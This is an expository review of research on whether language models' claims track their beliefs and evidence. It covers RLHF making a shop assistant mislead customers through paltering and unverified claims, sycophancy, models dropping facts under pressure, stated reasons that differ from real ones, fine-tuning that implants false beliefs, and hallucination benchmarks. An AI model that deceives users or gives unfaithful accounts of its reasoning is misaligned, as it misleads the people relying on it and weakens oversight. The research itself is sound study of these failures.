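A consistent liar, who asserts only what it thinks is false, gets the same score as an honest speaker. This is deliberate, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it. The sign of r distinguishes the two. The formula gives no result for the last row, because a model that asserts everything has no statements in the y = 0 group. It therefore can't score a salesman who says yes to every question, even though he is clearly indifferent to the truth.

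The index also doesn't account for how high the credences are. A model with credences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 that asserts the first two statements scores 0.11, which looks good, even though its credences imply that both claims are probably false.

### Training a shop assistant to please

Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training that reinforces the answers people rate highly. In their simulated shop, a customer sees the prices of three products and asks an assistant which of them has some feature, such as a HEPA filter in a vacuum cleaner. The assistant also has a table of product details. The researchers created 3,600 scenarios by editing the cheapest product's entry so that the feature was listed as present, listed as absent or left unspecified. They compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before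 and after training that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction.

They measured the model's credence by asking it in a separate query whether the product had the feature, with "yes" and "no" as numbered options, and taking the probability of the first token of its reply. Another language model read the conversation with the customer and recorded what the assistant had claimed.

The index rose from 0.379 to 0.665 after the training. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature.

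| Entry in the assistant's table | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After the training, the assistant's claims depended much less on the evidence in its table. Liang and colleagues think the training made the model "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than it confused the model about the products, because the claims diverged from the credences as well as from the facts. However, the credences come from the model's answer to another question, which had no "I don't know" option, and not directly from its activations.

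They also counted four kinds of misleading speech, again using a language model as the judge. The last two columns give estimates of how much each kind changed the benefit people got from their purchases. Negative numbers mean worse outcomes.

| Kind of speech | Example | Increase after RLHF | Effect on buyers before | Effect on buyers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | A car that combines "style, charm, and adventure" | 39.8% | +0.11 | +0.08 |
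| Weasel words | "Studies suggest our product may help" | 26.8% | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Paltering (true but misleading) | Praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its high risks | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | Promising a quick-start button that the product data don't mention | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Paltering became the most harmful of the four. The index can miss it, because every sentence in a paltering answer may be true and match the model's credence. The deception lies in what the answer omits, which a correlation between single claims and credences can't detect.

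The increases were much smaller, below 10 percent, on two other question sets, one about products and advice and the other about politics. People also found these kinds of speech hard to identify. Human raters agreed with each other at between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although the judge matched the majority verdict in 70 to 90 percent of cases. The experiment shows that post-training can make a model's claims match its credences less closely when it rewards pleasing the customer. Post-training that rewards accuracy might have the opposite effect.

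Liang and colleagues also report a Bullshit Index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. These scores look very bad, but they are hard to interpret. In every scenario tested, the assistant had an unfavourable fact to disclose, so the statement in question was always true. If a model gives all such statements a credence close to 1, its credences barely vary, and their correlation with its claims could be near zero even if it disclosed most of the facts.

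### How certain an answer sounds

The index treats a claim as either made or not made, but prose can express degrees of confidence. The same claim can follow "it is certain that" or "there is a possibility that". In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) tested whether an answer's assertiveness, or how sure it sounds, follows the model's certainty.

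To build a scorer for assertiveness, the researchers had fourteen people rate 800 texts, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments, scientific writing and text by language models. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict the ratings, which cut the average squared error by more than half compared with earlier methods. They used this scorer on GPT-4's explanations of why various political statements were true or false. The correlation between the assertiveness of an explanation and GPT-4's certainty was only 0.3.

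In a survey, 467 Americans each rated four explanations. Their ratings correlated fairly well with the scorer's (0.593) but poorly with the model's certainty (0.145). The scorer's ratings also correlated poorly with certainty (0.054). Both correlations with certainty are artificially low because the researchers had GPT-4o write a more assertive and a less assertive version of each original explanation, which changed the tone but not the certainty. Among the explanations with the middle level of assertiveness, the correlations with certainty were still weak, at 0.194 for the human ratings and 0.140 for the scorer's.

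The "internal certainty" in this study comes from an uncertainty score that GPT-4 wrote next to each verdict. The researchers adjusted the scores to match the model's actual accuracy on other statements. The study therefore compares the tone of a model's prose with a number the same model wrote, not with a direct measure of its internal state. A mismatch is still a problem for readers, who usually see only the prose.

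Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, came closer to the model's internal states. They studied models that write out long reasoning before answering, and compared how decisive each step sounded with three measures of confidence. One measure uses the probabilities of the tokens, another combines these with activations from earlier steps, and the third restarts the model from the same point ten times and counts how often it produces a consistent step. The faithfulness of a step is

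F = 1 − |D − C|,

where D is its decisiveness and C is the model's confidence, both from 0 to 1. A step that sounds 0.9 decisive when the confidence is 0.6 scores 0.7.

Across the main tests, the models mostly scored between 0.64 and 0.78. Gani and colleagues call this moderate, but the formula makes high scores easy to get. If a model's confidence always stayed between 0.6 and 0.9 and it wrote every step in the same tone, rated 0.75, it would never score below 0.85, even though readers could learn nothing from its tone.

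An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 illustrates the difference between being overconfident and misstating confidence. It got only 6.3 percent of the answers right on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The average decisiveness of its prose was 0.68, and its average confidence was between 0.65 and 0.73, depending on the measure. On average, the prose was about as confident as the model, and the main problem was that the model's confidence was too high.

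Hesitant prose can also misrepresent a model's confidence. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned on long reasoning texts generated by DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level questions, the fine-tuned version scored 0.46 for decisiveness, compared with 0.80 for the original, because it questioned and corrected itself more often. Its confidence was slightly higher on both reported measures. It had learned to write as if in doubt, so a reader who took "wait, let me check" as a sign of uncertainty would have been misled.

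Prompts that asked the models to express their uncertainty faithfully hardly changed the scores. The three measures also gave different results for the same text, and the repeated-sampling measure gave the lowest faithfulness. A model may therefore have no single level of confidence to express. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that the levels of confidence behind different hedging phrases overlapped heavily, though larger models separated them somewhat better.

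### When actions depart from beliefs

Models that work as agents choose actions as well as words, and their actions can also conflict with what they internally represent. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simple maze, where the agent, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it received a text map, wrote out its reasoning and moved in one of four directions. The researchers analysed 3,194 of these decisions.

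They used probes to estimate what the model believed about its position, the key and the door. They estimated how much it valued each situation by working backwards from its moves, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move, given the model's beliefs, minus the expected value of the move it made.

Suppose the probes give an 80 percent chance that the agent is in square A and a 20 percent chance that it is in square B. Moving up is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, while moving left is worth 0 in A and 1 in B. Moving up therefore has an expected value of 0.8, and moving left has an expected value of 0.2. If the agent moves left, the gap between its action and the best one is 0.6.

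When Okcu and colleagues made the model move without reasoning, the average gap was 0.467. It was 0.268 after reasoning, so the moves fitted the beliefs better. But the beliefs had not become more precise. In situations the probe hadn't been trained on, it located the agent to within one square 95.5 percent of the time before reasoning and 60.8 percent afterwards.

The size of the gap depends on how accurate the estimated values are, and they were not very accurate. They predicted only 29.2 percent of new moves made without reasoning and 45.2 percent of moves made after reasoning, while guessing among four directions would get 25 percent right. A large gap could therefore mean that the researchers misjudged what the model valued, and part of the fall in the gap could come from better estimates.

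Three cases are easier to interpret. In each, the model walked into a wall even though it had correctly answered a separate question about whether that direction was blocked. These cases show that this can happen, but not that it is common.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. In the median decision, its choice stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the model also explicitly committed to a move in the text, and its forced choice had almost always settled before that, by a median of 523 tokens. Someone reading the text in between could think the model was still weighing its options.

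The written reasoning still affected the model's choice. The researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The added sentence switched the forced choice every time if the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 percent of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6 percent of cases. The maze was the same throughout, so an unsupported assertion outweighed the model's information about it.

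Editing the activations directly had much less effect. The researchers could predict how settled the model's choice was from the activations at one place in the network, but pushing those activations towards a particular move produced that move only 3.6 percent of the time, no more often than a random push did.

### How a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

These experiments show mismatches between internal states and output, but not how they arise. In 2025, interpretability researchers found part of the explanation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They broke its activations down into features, which are patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these features strengthen or weaken one another.

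The model didn't recognise the name Michael Batkin. When asked in chat which sport he plays, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of such a person. When given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the chat format, it wrote "Pickleball". The difference comes from post-training, which seems to have made declining the default in chat. A group of "can't answer" features activates whenever the text is formatted as a conversation with a user. For a well-known name such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

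The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they strengthened the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they weakened those features for Michael Jordan, it sometimes expressed uncertainty. But strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and many of the changes had to be very large to have an effect, so the features the researchers found are only part of the mechanism.

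*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) had found similar signals using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these parts indicated whether the model could recall facts about a person or thing. Adjusting them could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about entities it didn't.

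Familiarity with a person's name is poor evidence for a particular claim about them. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and weakening them further eventually made the model decline to answer. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, Haiku responded that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

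Kalai's birthday may be a similar case. A model could easily recognise his name, which appears on many papers, but his birthday appears rarely if at all. This is only a guess, because nobody has traced the mechanism in DeepSeek-V3.

Recognition also fails the test of changing the evidence. If someone removed every mention of a celebrity's birthday from the training data, the name would remain just as familiar. The opposite error is also possible. If a user pasted in a biography of someone the model had never encountered, the model would have good grounds for an answer but would need some signal other than recognition to override its default of not answering.

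### Commitment comes early and correction late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components that determine whether a model answers or abstains. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with documents that lacked the necessary information.

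The scores for a model's first token usually predicted whether it would answer or abstain. The commit-abstain margin is the highest score of any token that could begin an answer, minus the highest score of any token that could begin a phrase such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence". In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on an unanswerable question, which made the top answering token about 26 times as likely as the top abstaining one. In 97.6 percent of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain.

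The margin helped predict whether a question was answerable, with an average AUROC of 0.811. But it still favoured answering on 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 to 41 percent across models.

A model adds up the outputs of its components before it scores the next token, so the researchers could calculate how much each component contributed to the margin. To find the important components, they attached an adjustable gate to each one and tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates toward open, and in a separate run toward closed. The components whose gates resisted the push were the important ones, about 5 percent of the total in the median model.

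Components that promote answering tended to come earlier in the network than components that promote abstention. Even when a model eventually abstained, the margin usually grew in favour of answering through the first 80 percent of the layers and then dropped sharply. When a model answered an unanswerable question, this late drop was too small to tip the margin towards abstention.

Nguyen and colleagues then amplified each group of components by up to three times. The table shows the average results.

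| Change | Answers unanswerable questions | Abstains on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Amplify the components that promote answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Amplify the components that promote abstention | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Amplification reduced one kind of error and increased the other. It changed how often the models answered without making them better at distinguishing questions they could answer from those they couldn't. Even amplifying the components that promote abstention a thousandfold didn't eliminate unsupported answers.

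Removing the components that promote abstention made the models answer more often, as expected. But removing the components that promote answering also made them answer more often, and lowered the average AUROC by 0.17. Those components evidently help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, so "promotes answering" is an incomplete description of them.

The best evidence that models fail to use what they represent comes from a small classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the separate contributions of these components. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4 percent of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the model's own margin, and reduced unnecessary abstentions from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. A classifier trained on the same number of randomly chosen components did no better overall than the margin. The model therefore loses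 some of the information in the components when it adds up their contributions.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these hallucinations reflect a failure of control rather than a lack of knowledge. Yona and colleagues, however, suspect that models often lack the information to tell their correct answers from their errors. They cite AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85 for confidence signals on realistic factual questions. In their simulation, reducing the error rate from 25 to 5 percent using a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71 required withholding 52 percent of the correct answers.

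The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different questions. Nguyen and colleagues studied questions that nobody could answer from the information available, and didn't test wrong answers to answerable ones. A model can detect from the prompt that a document is missing, but if it has learned a wrong birthday as fact, it may have no sign of the error and therefore no internal doubt to express.

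## Do a model's claims change when the evidence changes?

Researchers can test whether a model's claims track the evidence by changing the evidence and comparing the answers, without looking inside the model. Claims that track the evidence should weaken when they lose support, strengthen when good evidence arrives, and stay the same when a user pushes back without giving evidence. A model has to do all three, because one that never changed its answers would resist pressure but also ignore every correction.

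### When a claim loses its support

A model that loses one reason for a claim should keep the claim if the remaining evidence still supports it. Suppose a conference programme and a biography both give Kalai's birthday as 14 October, and the user then tells the model to disregard the programme. The biography still supports the date, so the answer should stay the same. If the programme were the only source, the model should withdraw the date.

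Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, gave ten open-weight models problems where withdrawing a statement should change the answer and problems where it should not. In the simplest, the model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. In one version, candidate A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and the prompt says that B has priority. The models chose correctly at this stage. The researchers then withdrew the statement about priority and asked again. B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. In the other version, a different candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

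When a user withdraws part R of the original evidence E₀, the right answer is whatever follows from the remaining evidence, E₁ = E₀ \ R. Withdrawing "B has priority" doesn't imply that B lacks priority, let alone that B is disqualified.

The models were right 93.1 percent of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7 percent of the time when it should have stayed the same. In more than half of the latter cases, they gave up a correct answer that was still supported. The table also includes bAbI, which involves tracking changing situations, and FOLIO and ProofWriter, which test logical inference. "With reasoning" means the model wrote a short reason before its second answer.

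| Task | Correct before withdrawal | Should stay: direct answer | Should stay: with reasoning | Should change: direct answer | Should change: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

The models scored low on ProofWriter partly because they got only about half of those problems right before any evidence was withdrawn. The candidate task gives the clearest result.

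The averages also hide large differences between models. On the candidate task, Llama-3.1-8B kept 91.1 percent of the answers it should have kept and changed 96.8 percent of those it should have changed. Qwen3-14B was right in every case where the answer should have changed, but it kept only 17.1 percent of the answers it should have kept. Its perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it reconsidered anything, because a model that dropped its answer after every withdrawal would do just as well on those cases. In some of the written reasoning, the model mistakenly treated the candidate who had lost priority as eliminated and compared only the other two.

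Telling the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on the answers they should have kept by only 3.2 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 for a general request to be accurate. Fine-tuning on examples of a task raised this accuracy by 31 to 53 points on that task. But models fine-tuned on the candidate problems gained only 2 to 6 points on the other three tasks, so they may mostly have learned how that puzzle works. All ten models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and stronger models may do better.

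These models react when a claim loses some of its support, but they often react as if it had lost all of it. To avoid this, a system has to work out what other support the claim has, which would be easier if the system had stored its reasons for the claim.

### Pressure without evidence

A user who offers no evidence can still insist, flatter or argue. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five very well-established facts. They claimed that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. The models began by rejecting the false claims, and the researchers then worked through as many as 20 challenges of four kinds:

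- **Relational:** the user appeals to friendship or trust, for instance by asking the model to trust the user rather than the anonymous texts it learned from.
- **Epistemic:** the user argues that the model only repeats its training data and has no way to check it.
- **Concession exploitation:** the user turns the model's earlier admissions against it. If it accepted a credence of 50 percent in some other claim, the user demands the same here.
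- **Meta-argumentative:** the user describes how the model is arguing and ignores what it says.

None of these is evidence about the shape of the Earth, but Sokol and colleagues got each of the 16 models to give up a fact it had defended. Appeals to trust were enough for the October models, which typically held out for three to eight turns. Some of the February models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals but gave in to philosophical arguments. They typically conceded that their confidence came from training, applied this concession to the fact in question, and then dropped the fact.

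The study shows that pressure can make models abandon their commitments, but it doesn't report what share they abandoned. The researchers ran each conversation five times and recorded whether the model gave way at least once, so the results don't show how often it did. They counted both endorsing the false claim and openly suspending judgement as giving way.

It is worse for a model to say the Earth is flat than to suspend judgement. The argument that a model can't check its training data applies equally to "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round", so at most it is a reason to be less confident about everything. Suspending judgement takes this sceptical argument further than most people would, but it doesn't favour one side without a reason.

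Some of the models may also have been pretending to agree. The researchers asked for sincere agreement and excluded openly hypothetical answers, but a model can pretend without saying so. They didn't try the same conversations on people, who also sometimes agree with someone to end an argument. But a person who can't find the flaw in a clever proof that 2 + 2 = 5 can still be sure there is one, whereas the models that gave way defended the fact only until they ran out of rebuttals.

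### Reliable and unreliable sources

Resisting pressure is useful only if the model still responds to good evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested both in four recent models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a statement supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the statement.

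The models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools much more often than they followed the user. When the researchers gave a source a track record, such as the percentage of earlier questions it had answered correctly, the models followed it more often the better its record was. If the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually sided with the source. Tracking the evidence requires all of this. But a user who merely reported what a lookup tool had returned influenced most of the models nearly as much as the tool itself did, even though a user can misreport or invent a result.

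Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, seems to occur because models give too much weight to the user's belief as evidence. People often explain it instead as an attempt to win approval. To test that explanation, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's mistaken belief had about the same effect in both cases.

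A model that agrees less with users may also accept fewer suggestions from other sources. In a further test, the model's first answer was wrong on half of the questions, and the suggested answer was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. On a test of sycophancy alone, Opus 5 would look much better. But when a trustworthy source made the suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it only 27 percent of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 98 percent of the time. A model that tracked its evidence well would adopt the trustworthy source's suggestions much more often than the user's. The difference was 6 points for Opus 5 and 20 for Sonnet 5.

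A model that is surer of its first answer has reason to change it less often, whoever disagrees, and this could explain part of the difference between the two. It can't explain why, within a single model, instructions meant to reduce sycophancy also reduced responsiveness to reliable sources, even though they warned only against deferring to the user. The reductions in deference to the user and in responsiveness to reliable sources were closely correlated (0.87).

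The researchers found part of the cause in two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They gave each weight w a score, −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, where ℓ is the penalty for an answer that wrongly defers to the user. The score estimates how much less likely that answer would become if w were zero. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers and set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the others to zero, about one in ten million. The models then deferred to users less and did about as well as before on standard tests, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85 percent when they repeated the original search with new examples. This suggests that the two behaviours depend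 only partly on the same weights.

### How far should a source move a model?

Probability theory can say how much weight a source deserves. Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives option A a credence of 0.8 and each of the others about 0.067. A source then says that the answer is B. If the source is right with probability r, and its mistakes fall equally on the three wrong options, B becomes more probable than A when

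0.067 × r > 0.8 × (1 − r)/3.

For a source that is correct 90 percent of the time, the left side is 0.060 and the right side is 0.027, so the model should switch to B. For a source that is correct half the time, the figures are 0.033 and 0.133, so it should stay with A. But a model that started with a credence of 0.97 in A should stay with A in both cases.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) varied the reliability stated in the prompt for a source that recommended a wrong answer, and measured how often models followed that source.

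| Stated reliability of the source | Claude follows it | Gemma follows it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| 90% | 20.3% | 58.6% |

Claude and Gemma both responded most to the most reliable source. GPT-5.4's responses varied comparatively little across the three levels of reliability, and Qwen3-32B followed sources of low and high reliability at similar rates. We can't tell from these figures whether Claude followed the sources too little or Gemma too much, because that depends on how confident each model was in its own answer.

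A model can also recognise the better source and not use that information, much as it can have an internal signal of doubt and not express it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) gave models conflicting statements from sources with different track records. Three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the more reliable source 99 to 100 percent of the time. But when the researchers swapped the sources' track records, these models' choices shifted by at most 4 percentage points. Other models that were equally good at identifying the better source shifted much more.

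In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), all the tested models preferred information with a named source to information without one. This preference is sensible if readers can check the source, but anyone can add a name to a false statement.

### Training on documents marked as false

The sources in these experiments appear in the prompt, but most of what a model can say comes from training, where source reliability seems to matter much less. To implant each false claim, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) in *Believe It or Not* fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The method often worked well. The models used the false information in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and many of the implanted claims survived several rounds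 of argument with another model.

The researchers then put a disclaimer at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. These warnings weakened belief in egregious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on more plausible ones, which included the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. When the researchers asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily noticed the disclaimer and said the contents were false.

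The apparent authority of the documents didn't matter much either. Models believed the claims equally strongly whether Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat, although that edit changed more of the text. A claim's prior plausibility mattered a great deal. On most measures, the probability the model gave to the false version before fine-tuning accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in how strongly it believed the claim afterward.

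A likely reason is that training penalizes the model only for predicting the next word badly. A warning at the top of a page doesn't change the words below it, so the model still has to learn to predict them. However, one kind of label worked when the researchers trained on chats instead of documents. They told the model to pretend that the false claims were true, and it stopped asserting them once the instruction was removed. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

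This experiment is more extreme than normal training, where a false claim seldom appears in thousands of documents that all agree. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found in 2024 that models may learn to favour reliable-looking documents during training. Still, if a warning in the same document can fail to stop a model from learning a false claim, a correction published elsewhere may well fail too.

### Confusing what is true with what the user believes

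Tracking also requires a claim to stay the same when irrelevant facts change. If a user says "I believe that the Earth is flat" and then asks whether they believe it, the answer is yes, whatever the Earth's shape. In 2025, Suzgun and colleagues reported that even capable models more often deny that the user holds a belief when the belief is false. Their benchmark, KaBLE, also includes questions about whether a claim is true, whether a third person such as Mary or James believes it, and whether one person knows what another knows. They had described the benchmark earlier in *Belief in the Machine* (2024).

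In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the test of the user's own beliefs with ten open-weight models, 1,000 statements and 18 ways of expressing an attitude. The right answer was always "Yes". The table shows how much more accurate the models were when the underlying statement was true.

| The user says | Accuracy on true statements minus accuracy on false ones |
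|---|---|
| "I vaguely remember that ..." | +50 points |
| "I am certain that ..." | +49 points |
| "I believe that ..." | +28 points |
| "I seriously doubt that ..." | −14 points |

One simple explanation for the reversal in the last row is that the models check whether the statement is true when they should only report the user's attitude to it. Checking favours the wrong answer when the user doubts something true, and the right answer when the user doubts something false. The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. In 43 percent of a sample of reasoning texts, the models mainly checked whether the statement was true. On false statements, the answers that followed such a check were right 25 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the rest.

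Telling the models not to check the facts raised their accuracy on false statements from 48 to 81 percent, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Requiring them to check the facts lowered it to 37 percent. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can separate belief from fact but often answer the wrong question.

This changes how to interpret the finding of Suzgun and colleagues but doesn't overturn it. The models' answers about what the user believed did depend on irrelevant facts, and even with the instruction, about one in five answers about false statements was wrong. Nguyen and Salim also didn't test the leading commercial models. The question itself is odd, because few people ask what they believe right after saying it, and a helpful listener might take the question as a request for a second opinion.

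### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

In the experiments described so far, the researchers chose which evidence to change. A user often has to rely on the model to explain what its answer is based on. That explanation is another claim, and it can be wrong even if the answer is right.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* tested such explanations in simple choices. In one version, a model chooses between two drugs that have low, medium or high ratings for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and names the attribute that mattered most. The researchers collected thousands of these choices from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, and used them to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. The probability p of choosing drug A is given by

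log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β × d, summing over the four attributes,

where d is how many levels A is ahead of B on an attribute, β is the weight of that attribute, and β₀ allows for a general preference for the option labelled A.

Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 0.6 for durability, 1.2 for safety and 0.5 for adherence, and β₀ is zero. Drug A is one level ahead on efficacy and two levels ahead on durability, but one level behind on both safety and adherence. The contributions are +1.5, +1.2, −1.2 and −0.5, which add up to 1.0 and give a 73 percent probability that the model chooses A. Efficacy contributes most, so if the model chooses A and gives durability as its reason, that doesn't match the inferred reason.

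The formula predicted 80.4 percent of the models' choices on new problems, so the choices were far from arbitrary. But the attribute a model named matched the inferred one only 61.0 percent of the time. Many of the mismatches occurred when the two largest contributions were nearly equal. The named and inferred attributes differed in 42 percent of those cases, compared with 11 percent when one contribution was clearly larger.

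The inferred reason could be wrong, since it comes from a simplified formula. The researchers therefore took 314 cases in which the inferred and stated reasons differed and removed one attribute at a time from the description of the drugs. Removing the inferred reason changed the model's choice in 59.2 percent of these cases, while removing the stated reason changed it in 36.0 percent. The stated reasons had some connection to what the choice depended on, but the inferred reasons were a better guide.

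Here the model gave its reason after choosing. Reasoning that a model writes out before answering might be more dependable, because it can affect the answer. A common test puts a hint toward a particular answer in the prompt and checks whether a model that used the hint mentions it in its reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that used a hint mentioned it only 1 to 20 percent of the time. More recent results vary widely. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, scores for how faithfully the reasoning reflected what produced the answer ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Training method predicted a model's score better than size did. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also cites evidence that reinforcement learning which rewards only correct answers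 lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

Other researchers edit the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes inserting errors to see whether the text that follows also goes wrong. Such tests can exaggerate how much the content matters, because *Why2Speak* (2026) found that disrupting the format of the reasoning was enough to change a model's behaviour. A fairer comparison, between partial reasoning and neutral filler text, showed that the model depended on the content of the reasoning to a modest but statistically reliable degree.

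An accurate answer with an invented reason fails the tracking test because changing the evidence the model cites doesn't change the answer. A reliabilist might still call the answer justified if the process behind it is usually right, but the user can't tell what that process depends on. Suppose a model recommends a drug and cites its safety, when the choice really depended on efficacy. Both the recommendation and the safety claim may be correct. If a new trial finds a serious side effect, a doctor who trusted the stated reason would expect the recommendation to change, but the model may well keep recommending the drug. If the trial instead finds that the drug hardly works, the model may stop recommending it, although the doctor had no reason to think the recommendation depended on efficacy.

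## How often do deployed systems make claims they have no grounds for?

A chatbot makes a claim without grounds when it states something it never learned, describes an image it never received, cites a source that doesn't support the claim, or reports a check that never took place. Testing firms, developers, a charity and a legal researcher have published figures on these failures. Each figure measures something different, so they can't be combined into one overall rate.

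### Questions the model can't answer

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* is a benchmark of factual recall from an independent firm that tests AI models. It launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. Each reply counts as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, and the "hallucination rate" is

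incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The rate excludes questions that the model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model guessed wrong instead of admitting that it didn't know. A rate of 50 percent therefore doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false.

The table gives figures from autumn 2026. "Effort" is the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

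| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives those for Opus 5.5 and for Carbon at high effort. The benchmark's current page, Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), lists the two lowest rates.

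The same page gives Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, the highest accuracy of any model (79 percent) and the highest net score (67). The net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions (Artificial Analysis, 2025). These scores imply that out of 100 questions, Fable gets 79 right and 12 wrong, and declines or partly answers the other 9. It therefore gives a wrong answer to 12 of the 21 questions it doesn't get right, a hallucination rate of about 57 percent. Because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 51 to 63 percent.

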